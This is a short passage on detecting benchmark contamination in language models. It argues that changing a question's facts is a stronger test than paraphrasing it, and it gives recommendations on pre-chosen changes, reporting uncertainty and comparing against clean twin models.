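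A small difference between scores on original and paraphrased tasks is also hard to interpret. In LeakScale, the leak raised both scores by an average of 6.3 points, so anyone who compared only those two might have concluded that there was no leak. Changing the facts of a question, so that the memorised answer becomes wrong, is a stronger test than changing its wording.

Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before scoring any model, so that researchers can't pick the ones that give the result they want. They also recommend reporting both scores with their uncertainty. A group that trains its own small models can also test a clean twin on both versions. If the twin's score falls just as much, the new version is simply harder.
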